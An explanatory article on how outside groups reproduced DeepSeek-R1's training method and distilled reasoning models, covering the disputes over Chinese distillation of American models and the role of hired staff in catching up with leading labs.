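DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero. It did not release the training data or the settings for the main training stages, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, says R1-Zero's training questions came "from unknown sources".

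Outside groups had an affordable result to reproduce. DeepSeek had also tried R1-Zero's method on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and had reported 47% on AIME 2024. Anyone could download the same model and try to match that score.

Hugging Face announced the broadest plan, Open-R1, in January 2025. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists its three stages: fine-tuning on R1's outputs, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and the full R1 pipeline. By May, Open-R1 had a widely used collection of 220,000 mathematics problems with R1's solutions, but the survey's list of reinforcement-learning reproductions includes no Open-R1 model. Other groups started with smaller projects, such as TinyZero, a low-cost Berkeley project that was public by March and applied PPO to a Qwen model with 3 billion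 weights.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and elsewhere, tried the method on ten base models, which are models fresh from pretraining. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, they trained each model with plain GRPO on about 8,000 school and competition problems. Three other teams published in the same month, and the table compares the main results. The last column gives the average over many attempts at each problem, except where noted.

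| Project | Starting model | Training questions | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own experiment (January 2025) | Qwen2.5-32B | Not disclosed at the time | 47 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (March) | Qwen2.5-32B | About 8,000 | 27.2, up from 4.5 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (March) | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | 48.1 |
| DAPO (17 March) | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 50, up from nearly 0 |
| Oat-Zero (21 March) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The harder problems in MATH, a public collection | 43.3, apparently from one attempt |

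Oat-Zero scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems. That looks remarkable for a model with 7 billion weights, trained in 27 hours on eight A100 chips, but a single attempt at so few problems can be badly misleading. Zeng and colleagues' model, trained from the same starting weights, scored 40.0% in a single attempt and averaged 24.0% over 32 attempts.

### What DAPO added to GRPO

The best account of what DeepSeek had left out comes from a team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and Tsinghua University. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, report that their first run with plain GRPO scored only 30, 17 points below DeepSeek's result from the same starting weights. SimpleRL-Zoo's 27.2 suggests that this was not just one team's mistake, though its training questions were easier. Yu and colleagues then made a series of changes:

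| Version | AIME 2024 (average of 32 attempts) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + only questions with mixed results | 50 |

They group these changes into four techniques, since two of the rows deal with overlong answers:

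- **Overlong answers.** The program cuts off an answer that reaches the maximum length and normally scores it as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound so far. Yu and colleagues first excluded such answers from the updates. They later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between, loses half a point.
- **Clipping.** With *ε* at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to certainty in one round, but a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. The model therefore had little chance to develop unusual steps that turned out well, and its answers to some questions soon became nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28. It left the lower limit at 0.2, because loosening that one would let the program push rare tokens down to zero.
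- **Equal weight for tokens.** GRPO first averages over the tokens within each answer, then over the answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Good long reasoning had too little influence, and long stretches of gibberish went almost unpunished. Yu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens at once.
- **Mixed results.** As the model improved, it answered more and more questions correctly every time, so more of each batch had zero advantage. The team kept generating answers until every question in the batch had at least one right and one wrong answer.

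For every row of the table, including the first, the team dropped GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model. It also rewrote the training problems so that every answer was a whole number, because a program can easily misjudge whether two formulas are equal. For a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6, the new version described the answer as *k* − *m*√*n* and asked for *k* + *m* + *n*, which is 19.

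The total gain of 20 points is large, but the gain from each step is less certain. A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so gains of one or two points could easily be chance differences between training runs. The gain from each technique also depends on the order in which the team added them. The table shows that these changes were enough to pass DeepSeek's score, but not that DeepSeek used them. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) still builds on all four techniques.

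### A simpler route to the same score

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) passed 47 without GRPO or any of DAPO's changes to it. The team, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, used ordinary PPO, rewarded only correct answers, and dropped the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Its model also scored slightly above DeepSeek's on MATH-500 (92.2 to 91.6) and GPQA Diamond (55.5 to 55.0), but these margins are too small to show that it was better.

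Parts of the set-up avoided the problems that Yu and colleagues had to fix. Hu and colleagues updated the model once on each batch of answers, then generated a new batch. The old and new probabilities are still equal when the program computes that update, so clipping has no effect. Hu and colleagues also removed questions that a model got right too often or never.

PPO's stability depended heavily on a setting called λ, which determines how far the program relies on the second network's predictions instead of the final reward. Training was unstable at 0.95 but steady at 1, which uses only the final reward. DeepSeek found the same pattern when it compared PPO with GRPO on a smaller model. PPO did much worse than GRPO at 0.95, a common default, and nearly as well at 1.

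Smaller models soon stopped improving when trained on the 7,500 problems in MATH, but kept improving on a larger and more varied set. This may explain part of SimpleRL-Zoo's lower result.

Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each of their steps used 8,192 answers, compared with DeepSeek's 512. Their 1,200 steps therefore used about 9.8 million answers. Ten times as many of DeepSeek's steps would have used about 6.1 million, so the smaller number of steps does not mean less computing. DAPO's claim to have used half as many steps as DeepSeek is a fairer comparison because each of its updates also used 512 answers, although it generated and discarded others.

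### Whether Qwen already had the skill

Nearly all of these projects started from Qwen2.5. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025), which introduced Oat-Zero, argues that this makes the results look more impressive than they are. In its tests, before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five sets of mathematics problems when the prompt contained only the question, but 0.0% when DeepSeek's R1 instructions were added. A team that started training with those instructions could therefore report a large improvement while the model was mostly recovering an ability it already had. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had pretrained the model on questions joined to their answers.

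They also tested V3's base model, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some answers. DeepSeek had presented such behaviour as something R1-Zero developed during training. It became more common after reinforcement learning, but answers that contained it were not necessarily more accurate. Part of the growth in answer length may also be an artefact of GRPO, the training algorithm. Because GRPO averages the loss within each answer, longer wrong answers are penalised less per token, which pushes the model towards long wrong answers. Yu and colleagues had described the same flaw four days earlier.

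Rulin Shao, Stella Li and colleagues reported an even stranger result in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. It describes three competing explanations:

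- Clipping may favour whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of program code.
- Qwen may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.
- The effect may depend on how strong the model is, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

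*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped Qwen but not Llama. The cause of this difference has not been settled. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the outcome depended heavily on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction. This fits the view that training can bring out an ability the model already has, even when the reward carries no information.

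These findings seriously weaken claims based on small Qwen models and MATH-500. They matter less for the comparison with DeepSeek's score of 47, because DeepSeek started from the same Qwen2.5-32B weights. They also do not rule out real learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 36.0% on AIME 2025, an exam held after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. That is 12 points below its score on the 2024 exam, but Alibaba's reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, fell by 16.5 points between the same two exams.

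Zeng and colleagues' results for other model families support the same conclusion. Mistral-Small-24B's average score over six tests rose from 27.6% to 49.6%, and the share of its answers that included checks or revisions of earlier steps grew from almost none to about half. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, but its AIME 2024 score stayed at 0.2%. The method therefore works outside Qwen, though a weak starting model limits the gains.

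### The revised paper of September 2025

DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, eight months after the model's release. In the supplement, DeepSeek first disclosed that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The $294,000 covers 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each, about 5% of the chip-hours used to train V3. It excludes earlier experiments on a model with 30 billion weights.

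The revised paper also gives settings that outsiders had been guessing at, including the clipping limit, *ε*. DeepSeek set it to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, compared with the usual 0.2 and DAPO's upper limit of 0.28. This allowed a token's probability to rise from 0.01 to 0.11 in one round and removed the lower limit. DeepSeek writes that this setting "plays a crucial role" and that too low a value makes the model worse. Yu and colleagues had correctly worked out that the upper limit was too tight, but had loosened it far less. DeepSeek doesn't say whether it used the same value in the 32-billion-weight experiment, so it is unclear whether the setting explains the 17-point gap.

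Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the DeepSeek-R1 paper for *Nature*, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. That is largely true of the algorithm, but the training questions are described less completely. DeepSeek counts about 88,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. But it also writes that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and went through the full set 1.6 times, which would require a set of about 208,000. Either R1-Zero trained on a different set or one of the figures is wrong.

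### The full-size run

The survey's table of reinforcement-learning reproductions lists 15 outside models. None has more than 32 billion weights, and none starts from V3. DAPO scored 50 on AIME 2024, the highest of the four March projects, while R1-Zero, with 671 billion weights, scored 77.9. Outside groups had reproduced DeepSeek's method on smaller models but had not shown that they could reproduce R1.

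The engineering is a more likely obstacle than computing costs alone. V3's base weights were public, and DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1-Zero at $202,000, for 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. But the software has to generate thousands of long answers with a very large mixture-of-experts model, score them, update the weights and start again, moving models in and out of the chips' memory between stages. In its list of contributions, DeepSeek credits several people with building this system, and one with keeping reinforcement learning stable for mixture-of-experts models. As with V3, there was also little to gain from an exact copy.

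## Training on another model's outputs

Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek got the same model to 72.6% by instead training it to imitate solutions written by R1. This method, called distillation, requires only a good pretrained model and the stronger model's answers, which most companies sell. It requires no paper, code or staff from the stronger model's developer.

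### How distillation works

An outside group sends questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, often discarding bad ones. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers one token at a time, as in pretraining.

The word "distillation" originally had a narrower technical meaning, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In the original technique, the student model usually learns from the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "big" 0.35, the student learns that either word fits. An outsider who buys answers usually sees only the word the teacher chose. Companies also distil their own models, for example by training a very large one that they never release and using its outputs to train smaller ones.

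Distillation can pass on what appears in the teacher model's answers, such as their tone, format, reasoning steps and facts, but not the teacher's architecture, training settings, training text or the many facts its answers never mention.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Researchers at Stanford released Alpaca on 13 March 2023, 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA. They started from 175 examples written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more instructions with answers, for less than $500 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

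Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its developers fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA for about $300, on some 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They had GPT-4 give marks out of 10 to answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). The developers called this test "fun and non-scientific". The marking was also generous, since LLaMA without any fine-tuning got 74% of ChatGPT's total, though in a separate comparison.

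Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether models trained on ChatGPT's answers were really close to ChatGPT. The Berkeley team fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens from a broad collection of those answers. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and judged the best imitation at least as good about 70% of the time.

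On tests with known answers, however, the imitation models did no better than plain LLaMA, and sometimes worse. These tests covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help, but starting with a larger model did.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation model and 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked again. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the raters had seen confident, well-organised answers and missed the mistakes in them.

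Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers similar to those in a test called Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on that test. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT's answers | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

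Trained on the narrow data, the larger model closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues advised open developers to build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers. They also expected that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's behaviour, but they could not test this because their best base model was well behind ChatGPT.

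### Copying worked solutions in 2025

OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek's R1 showed much more of theirs, so by January 2025 anyone could collect long worked solutions from them.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of solutions that would work. They gathered 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Gemini answer them. They removed questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, and picked 1,000 of the rest from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour that would cost about $14, not counting the work of choosing the questions.

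The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 of the 30 problems to 15. It solved two more when the program could prevent it from ending its reasoning and insert the word "Wait", which often led the model to find its own mistake.

Other groups used more solutions. The table combines results from Muennighoff and colleagues with results from Zhang and colleagues' survey of R1 reproductions. All the student models have 32 billion weights.

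| Student | Teacher | Solutions | Student's AIME 2024 score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 17,000 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 79.8 |
| OpenThoughts | R1 | 114,000 | 68.0 | 79.8 |
| Light-R1 | R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek's own | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 79.8 |

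Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's distilled model with about a tenth as much data, which its developers had filtered for difficulty. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples included 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and role-play.

Distillation also beat reinforcement learning from the same starting weights. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on R1's solutions to 920 past AIME problems, outperformed DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo. But the advantage isn't always large. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares average scores from experiments that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral each ran. Distillation led by 71.6 to 58.5 at DeepSeek, but only by 60.7 to 58.9 at Mistral.

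Some of these scores may be too high because the OpenThoughts and Bespoke-Stratos training data included part of MATH-500. On AIME 2025, a newer exam, OpenThoughts fell to 49.3 and Light-R1 to 64.3. Other models also did worse on that exam, so leaked questions may not explain the whole drop.

### Why reasoning was easier to copy

The starting models had improved greatly since LLaMA, and the choice of starting model strongly affected the 2025 results. With the same training data, Bespoke-Stratos scored 63.3 when it started from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 20.0 from one with 7 billion. OpenThoughts scored 68.0 and 31.3, respectively. This supports the 2023 finding that a student depends heavily on what it learned in pretraining.

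The answers also contained more to learn from. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly gave a finished explanation, but a reasoning model's output includes the attempts, checks and corrections that led to the answer. Only 53.6% of the solutions used to train s1 reached the right result, yet the model still improved, probably because it learned a way of working rather than new facts. In that sense the student models of 2025 also copied a style, but that style included checking each step, which helps to solve mathematics problems.

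Most of the questions had answers that a program could check, so developers could discard wrong solutions automatically. The s1 result suggests that discarding them helps less than one might expect. Checkable answers mattered more for testing, because a model can't raise its AIME score by sounding confident.

The tasks were also narrow. Most of the public collections are mainly mathematics and programming, so these projects resemble the successful experiment with factual questions more than the attempt to copy ChatGPT as a whole. s1 also improved on graduate-level science, from 49.0 to 59.6, but its training data included science questions.

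### The accusations against Chinese companies

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies got around regional blocks through resellers known as "transfer stations", and distillation is the core of their strategy.

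China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment. In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too. Chen and Li also object that the agencies published no evidence. Borrowing goes both ways to some extent, and Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

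The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of these, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, came out after R1's first release. DeepSeek could have used those only for later versions, so they can't explain how it caught up with o1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough to have contributed.

DeepSeek addressed part of the question in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. It writes that it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

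That statement doesn't cover training after pretraining, but DeepSeek's scores provide an indirect check. R1-Zero learned without any example solutions and scored 77.9 on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8 for R1. Any copied solutions in the later stages therefore can't have added much to R1's mathematical ability. They could have added more to other skills, since R1 scored 83.3 on a test of following instructions and R1-Zero scored 46.6. This reasoning relies on DeepSeek's own description of how it trained the two models.

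Chinese researchers have acknowledged some distillation in their own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe turning about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

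The two sides disagree most about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that the U.S. government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Elias Mercer, in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's separate account of campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories measures how much distillation contributed.

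The claim that training on another model's outputs was the main reason for fast replication is hard to defend for DeepSeek's early models. DeepSeek could not have learned V3's 8-bit training or its communication code from a chatbot's answers, and outside engineers have since used some of that code. The claim may be more accurate for newer models. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

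### The effect on measured lags

Distillation makes a matching score weak evidence that a group has worked out how to build the model it matched. In an extreme case, s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME 2024, 56.7 to 44.6, less than five months after o1-preview's release. But s1's developers had only fine-tuned an Alibaba model on a Google model's outputs, and s1 was still well behind o1-preview on graduate-level science, 59.6 to 73.3.

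Ben Cottier's stricter definition of replication requires training from random weights but doesn't restrict the source of the training text, so a model pretrained partly on GPT-4's answers could qualify. Since 2023, a group may also have trained on such answers unintentionally, as DeepSeek says it did, because many web pages contain them.

Training on another model's answers should raise scores most on the tasks those answers cover. This may partly explain why open models trail closed models by less on public benchmarks than on private ones, though training for the public benchmarks without copied answers would produce the same pattern.

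A company that withholds its model's paper, code and weights but sells access to it still lets others collect the model's answers and distil it. Hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, removes the most useful part of those answers, although the agencies say Chinese companies have ways to extract it. Outsiders can't distil a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

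Every student in the table of reasoning models scored below its teacher. A developer can train a student further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher could have found them. The Chinese company Skywork did this with DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-weight model. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has argued that because Chinese developers distil American models, they can "never get ahead of us", but that would follow only if they stopped at imitation.

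The agencies want American companies to detect large-scale querying and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If that works, the lag of later Chinese models could show how much the copied answers had helped. But in November 2026 the US government also announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, so either measure could cause a longer lag.

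## Hired insiders, newcomers and AI agents

A company that can't learn enough from a rival's papers or its model's answers can hire the people who built the model. Teams led by former OpenAI, Meta and Google researchers have produced strong models within months of starting work. Newcomers have also done well, most notably at DeepSeek. It is hard to compare the two groups because the companies that hired insiders usually also had a lot of money to spend on chips.

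### The TEA laser

The best-known study of how know-how moves between laboratories, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), traced the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America.

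Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Only four of the 12 transfers he traced involved someone moving long-term, so conversation was often enough. But Collins later reported that nobody succeeded when their only help came from a go-between who had never built the laser.

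The builders left things out of their published articles partly on purpose. One of the Canadian scientists told Collins that an article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and left them with the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this found it impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000 here.

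*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) describes a much longer delay. Western scientists took 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

Like the laser scientists, builders of language models leave working details out of their papers and often can't explain why a fix worked. One of those scientists had four theories of how the laser operated, and they contradicted each other.

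The biggest difference between copying a TEA laser and copying a language model is money. The equipment for a TEA laser cost £500 to £2,000, and most of it was standard in a laser laboratory. Someone who had built the simplest type could build another in a few days. So a laboratory that failed to build one probably lacked know-how, while a group that fails to copy GPT-3 may have the know-how but lack the chips.

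Software is also easier to copy than a laser. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. A training program contains all its settings, including the ones its authors thought unimportant. The Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2 couldn't reach GPT-2's developers, but they had another group's working code. The physicists' closest equivalent was an unusually detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers. One American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

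### Companies that hired insiders

The table shows how long four teams with experienced staff from other companies took to produce a competitive model.

| Company | Where key staff came from | Team formed | Model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Early 2021 | Unreleased model about as good as GPT-3 | About 6 months (a guess) |
| Mistral | Meta, DeepMind | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 5 months |
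| xAI | DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and others | March to July 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 | 4–8 months |
| Meta's new laboratory | OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic | Summer 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months |

Several GPT-3 authors, including first-listed author Tom Brown, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. A commenter in an online discussion of Ben Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021. That would be about 13 months after the GPT-3 paper and ten months before Meta published OPT-175B. But DeepMind had trained Gopher seven months after the paper, without GPT-3's authors.

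Two of Mistral's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had helped write the LLaMA paper at Meta. In Mistral's own tests, its first model beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had come out ten weeks earlier and has almost twice as many weights. Two Berkeley researchers had needed only three and a half months to match LLaMA 7B, but they were following a published recipe, while Mistral's founders improved on their own. Mistral did not disclose its training text, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from details the LLaMA paper had left out.

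xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported that Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, but trailed GPT-4.

These times run from the formation of a team, so they are not replication lags. By the same measure, the engineers who built OPT-175B were faster than all four teams, taking 78 days from the start of the project to a trained model. They had OpenAI's published settings and a large cluster ready to use, while the three start-ups had to raise money and find chips first.

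### Meta's recovery

Meta is the most useful case because it already had plenty of chips and experienced engineers. Its Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model in July 2024, but Llama 4 performed poorly in spring 2025, so the know-how that produced Llama 3.1 was evidently not enough for the next generation.

Meta responded by spending heavily on people. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the training-data supplier Scale AI (Fortune, 2026) and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. The laboratory's early recruits included seven people from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame (Jackson, 2025, *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*). Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was also a former OpenAI researcher (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

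The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as a model Anthropic had released two months earlier. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, places them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that the testing company Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. Meta thus went from a poor model to one of the leading ones in about 18 months.

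Meta's progress can't be credited to the new staff alone, because the company was also buying far more computing power. Forlini reports that Meta planned $145 billion in capital spending for 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power.

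Meta's efficiency figures are better evidence that people mattered. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company said it had rebuilt its training methods from the ground up in nine months, changing the model's architecture, optimization and choice of data. Meta said the new methods matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, one of its 2025 models, with less than a tenth of the compute, a gain that buying more chips can't explain. Some of the gain probably came from research that other companies, including DeepSeek, had published in the meantime, and a team without the new recruits could have used that research too.

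### Trade-secret suits

A company can legally hire a rival's engineers, but the engineers may not take the rival's files with them. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who planned to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had admitted in writing to stealing trade secrets about its Grok models, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li has denied wrongdoing, according to The American Bazaar's *Judge dismisses Musk's xAI lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A judge temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI, which then withdrew its job offer.

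xAI sued OpenAI itself the next month, alleging that it had recruited xAI's staff to get hold of source code and other secrets. In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) called the allegations unfounded. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI at about the same time, but the complaint did not identify any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026).

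Lin dismissed a revised version in June and did not let xAI revise it again. She found that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July that xAI has appealed.

California law makes such cases hard to win. Some other states let a company argue that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use its secrets, but in California the company has to show that the new employer actually acquired, disclosed or used them. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that use is especially hard to prove with language models. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training program, and even its developers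 can't fully trace an ability to a particular piece of code or data.

Courts sometimes treat very fast development as evidence of copying. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a start-up demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after its founder had left WeRide. An expert for WeRide said nobody could have developed this independently in that time, and the court temporarily restricted the start-up. This argument would be harder to make about language models. DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 in seven months, and two researchers matched LLaMA 7B in half that time, so a rival that catches up within a few months could plausibly have done so without copying.

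### Newcomers

Several groups have done well without insiders. The students behind OpenGPT-2 had never worked on language models, and EleutherAI's volunteers roughly matched one of the smaller GPT-3 models. DeepSeek is a much stronger case because it caught up with the best closed models.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five main papers and could establish the histories of 201. Of these, 49 had held a research position in the United States, and most of those 49 had stayed for a year or less, according to the Hoover Institution, which co-produced the study. More than half of the 201 had never studied or worked outside China.

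An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers 356 authors across seven DeepSeek papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had done so. DeepSeek's core team therefore seems to have more foreign experience than its staff as a whole, although some core members' careers may be unknown.

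Researchers with foreign experience also didn't necessarily have inside knowledge. A year at an American university would not have taught them how OpenAI trained GPT-4. A few people could have brought such knowledge to DeepSeek, but the figures make it unlikely that the company depended on hiring its rivals' staff.

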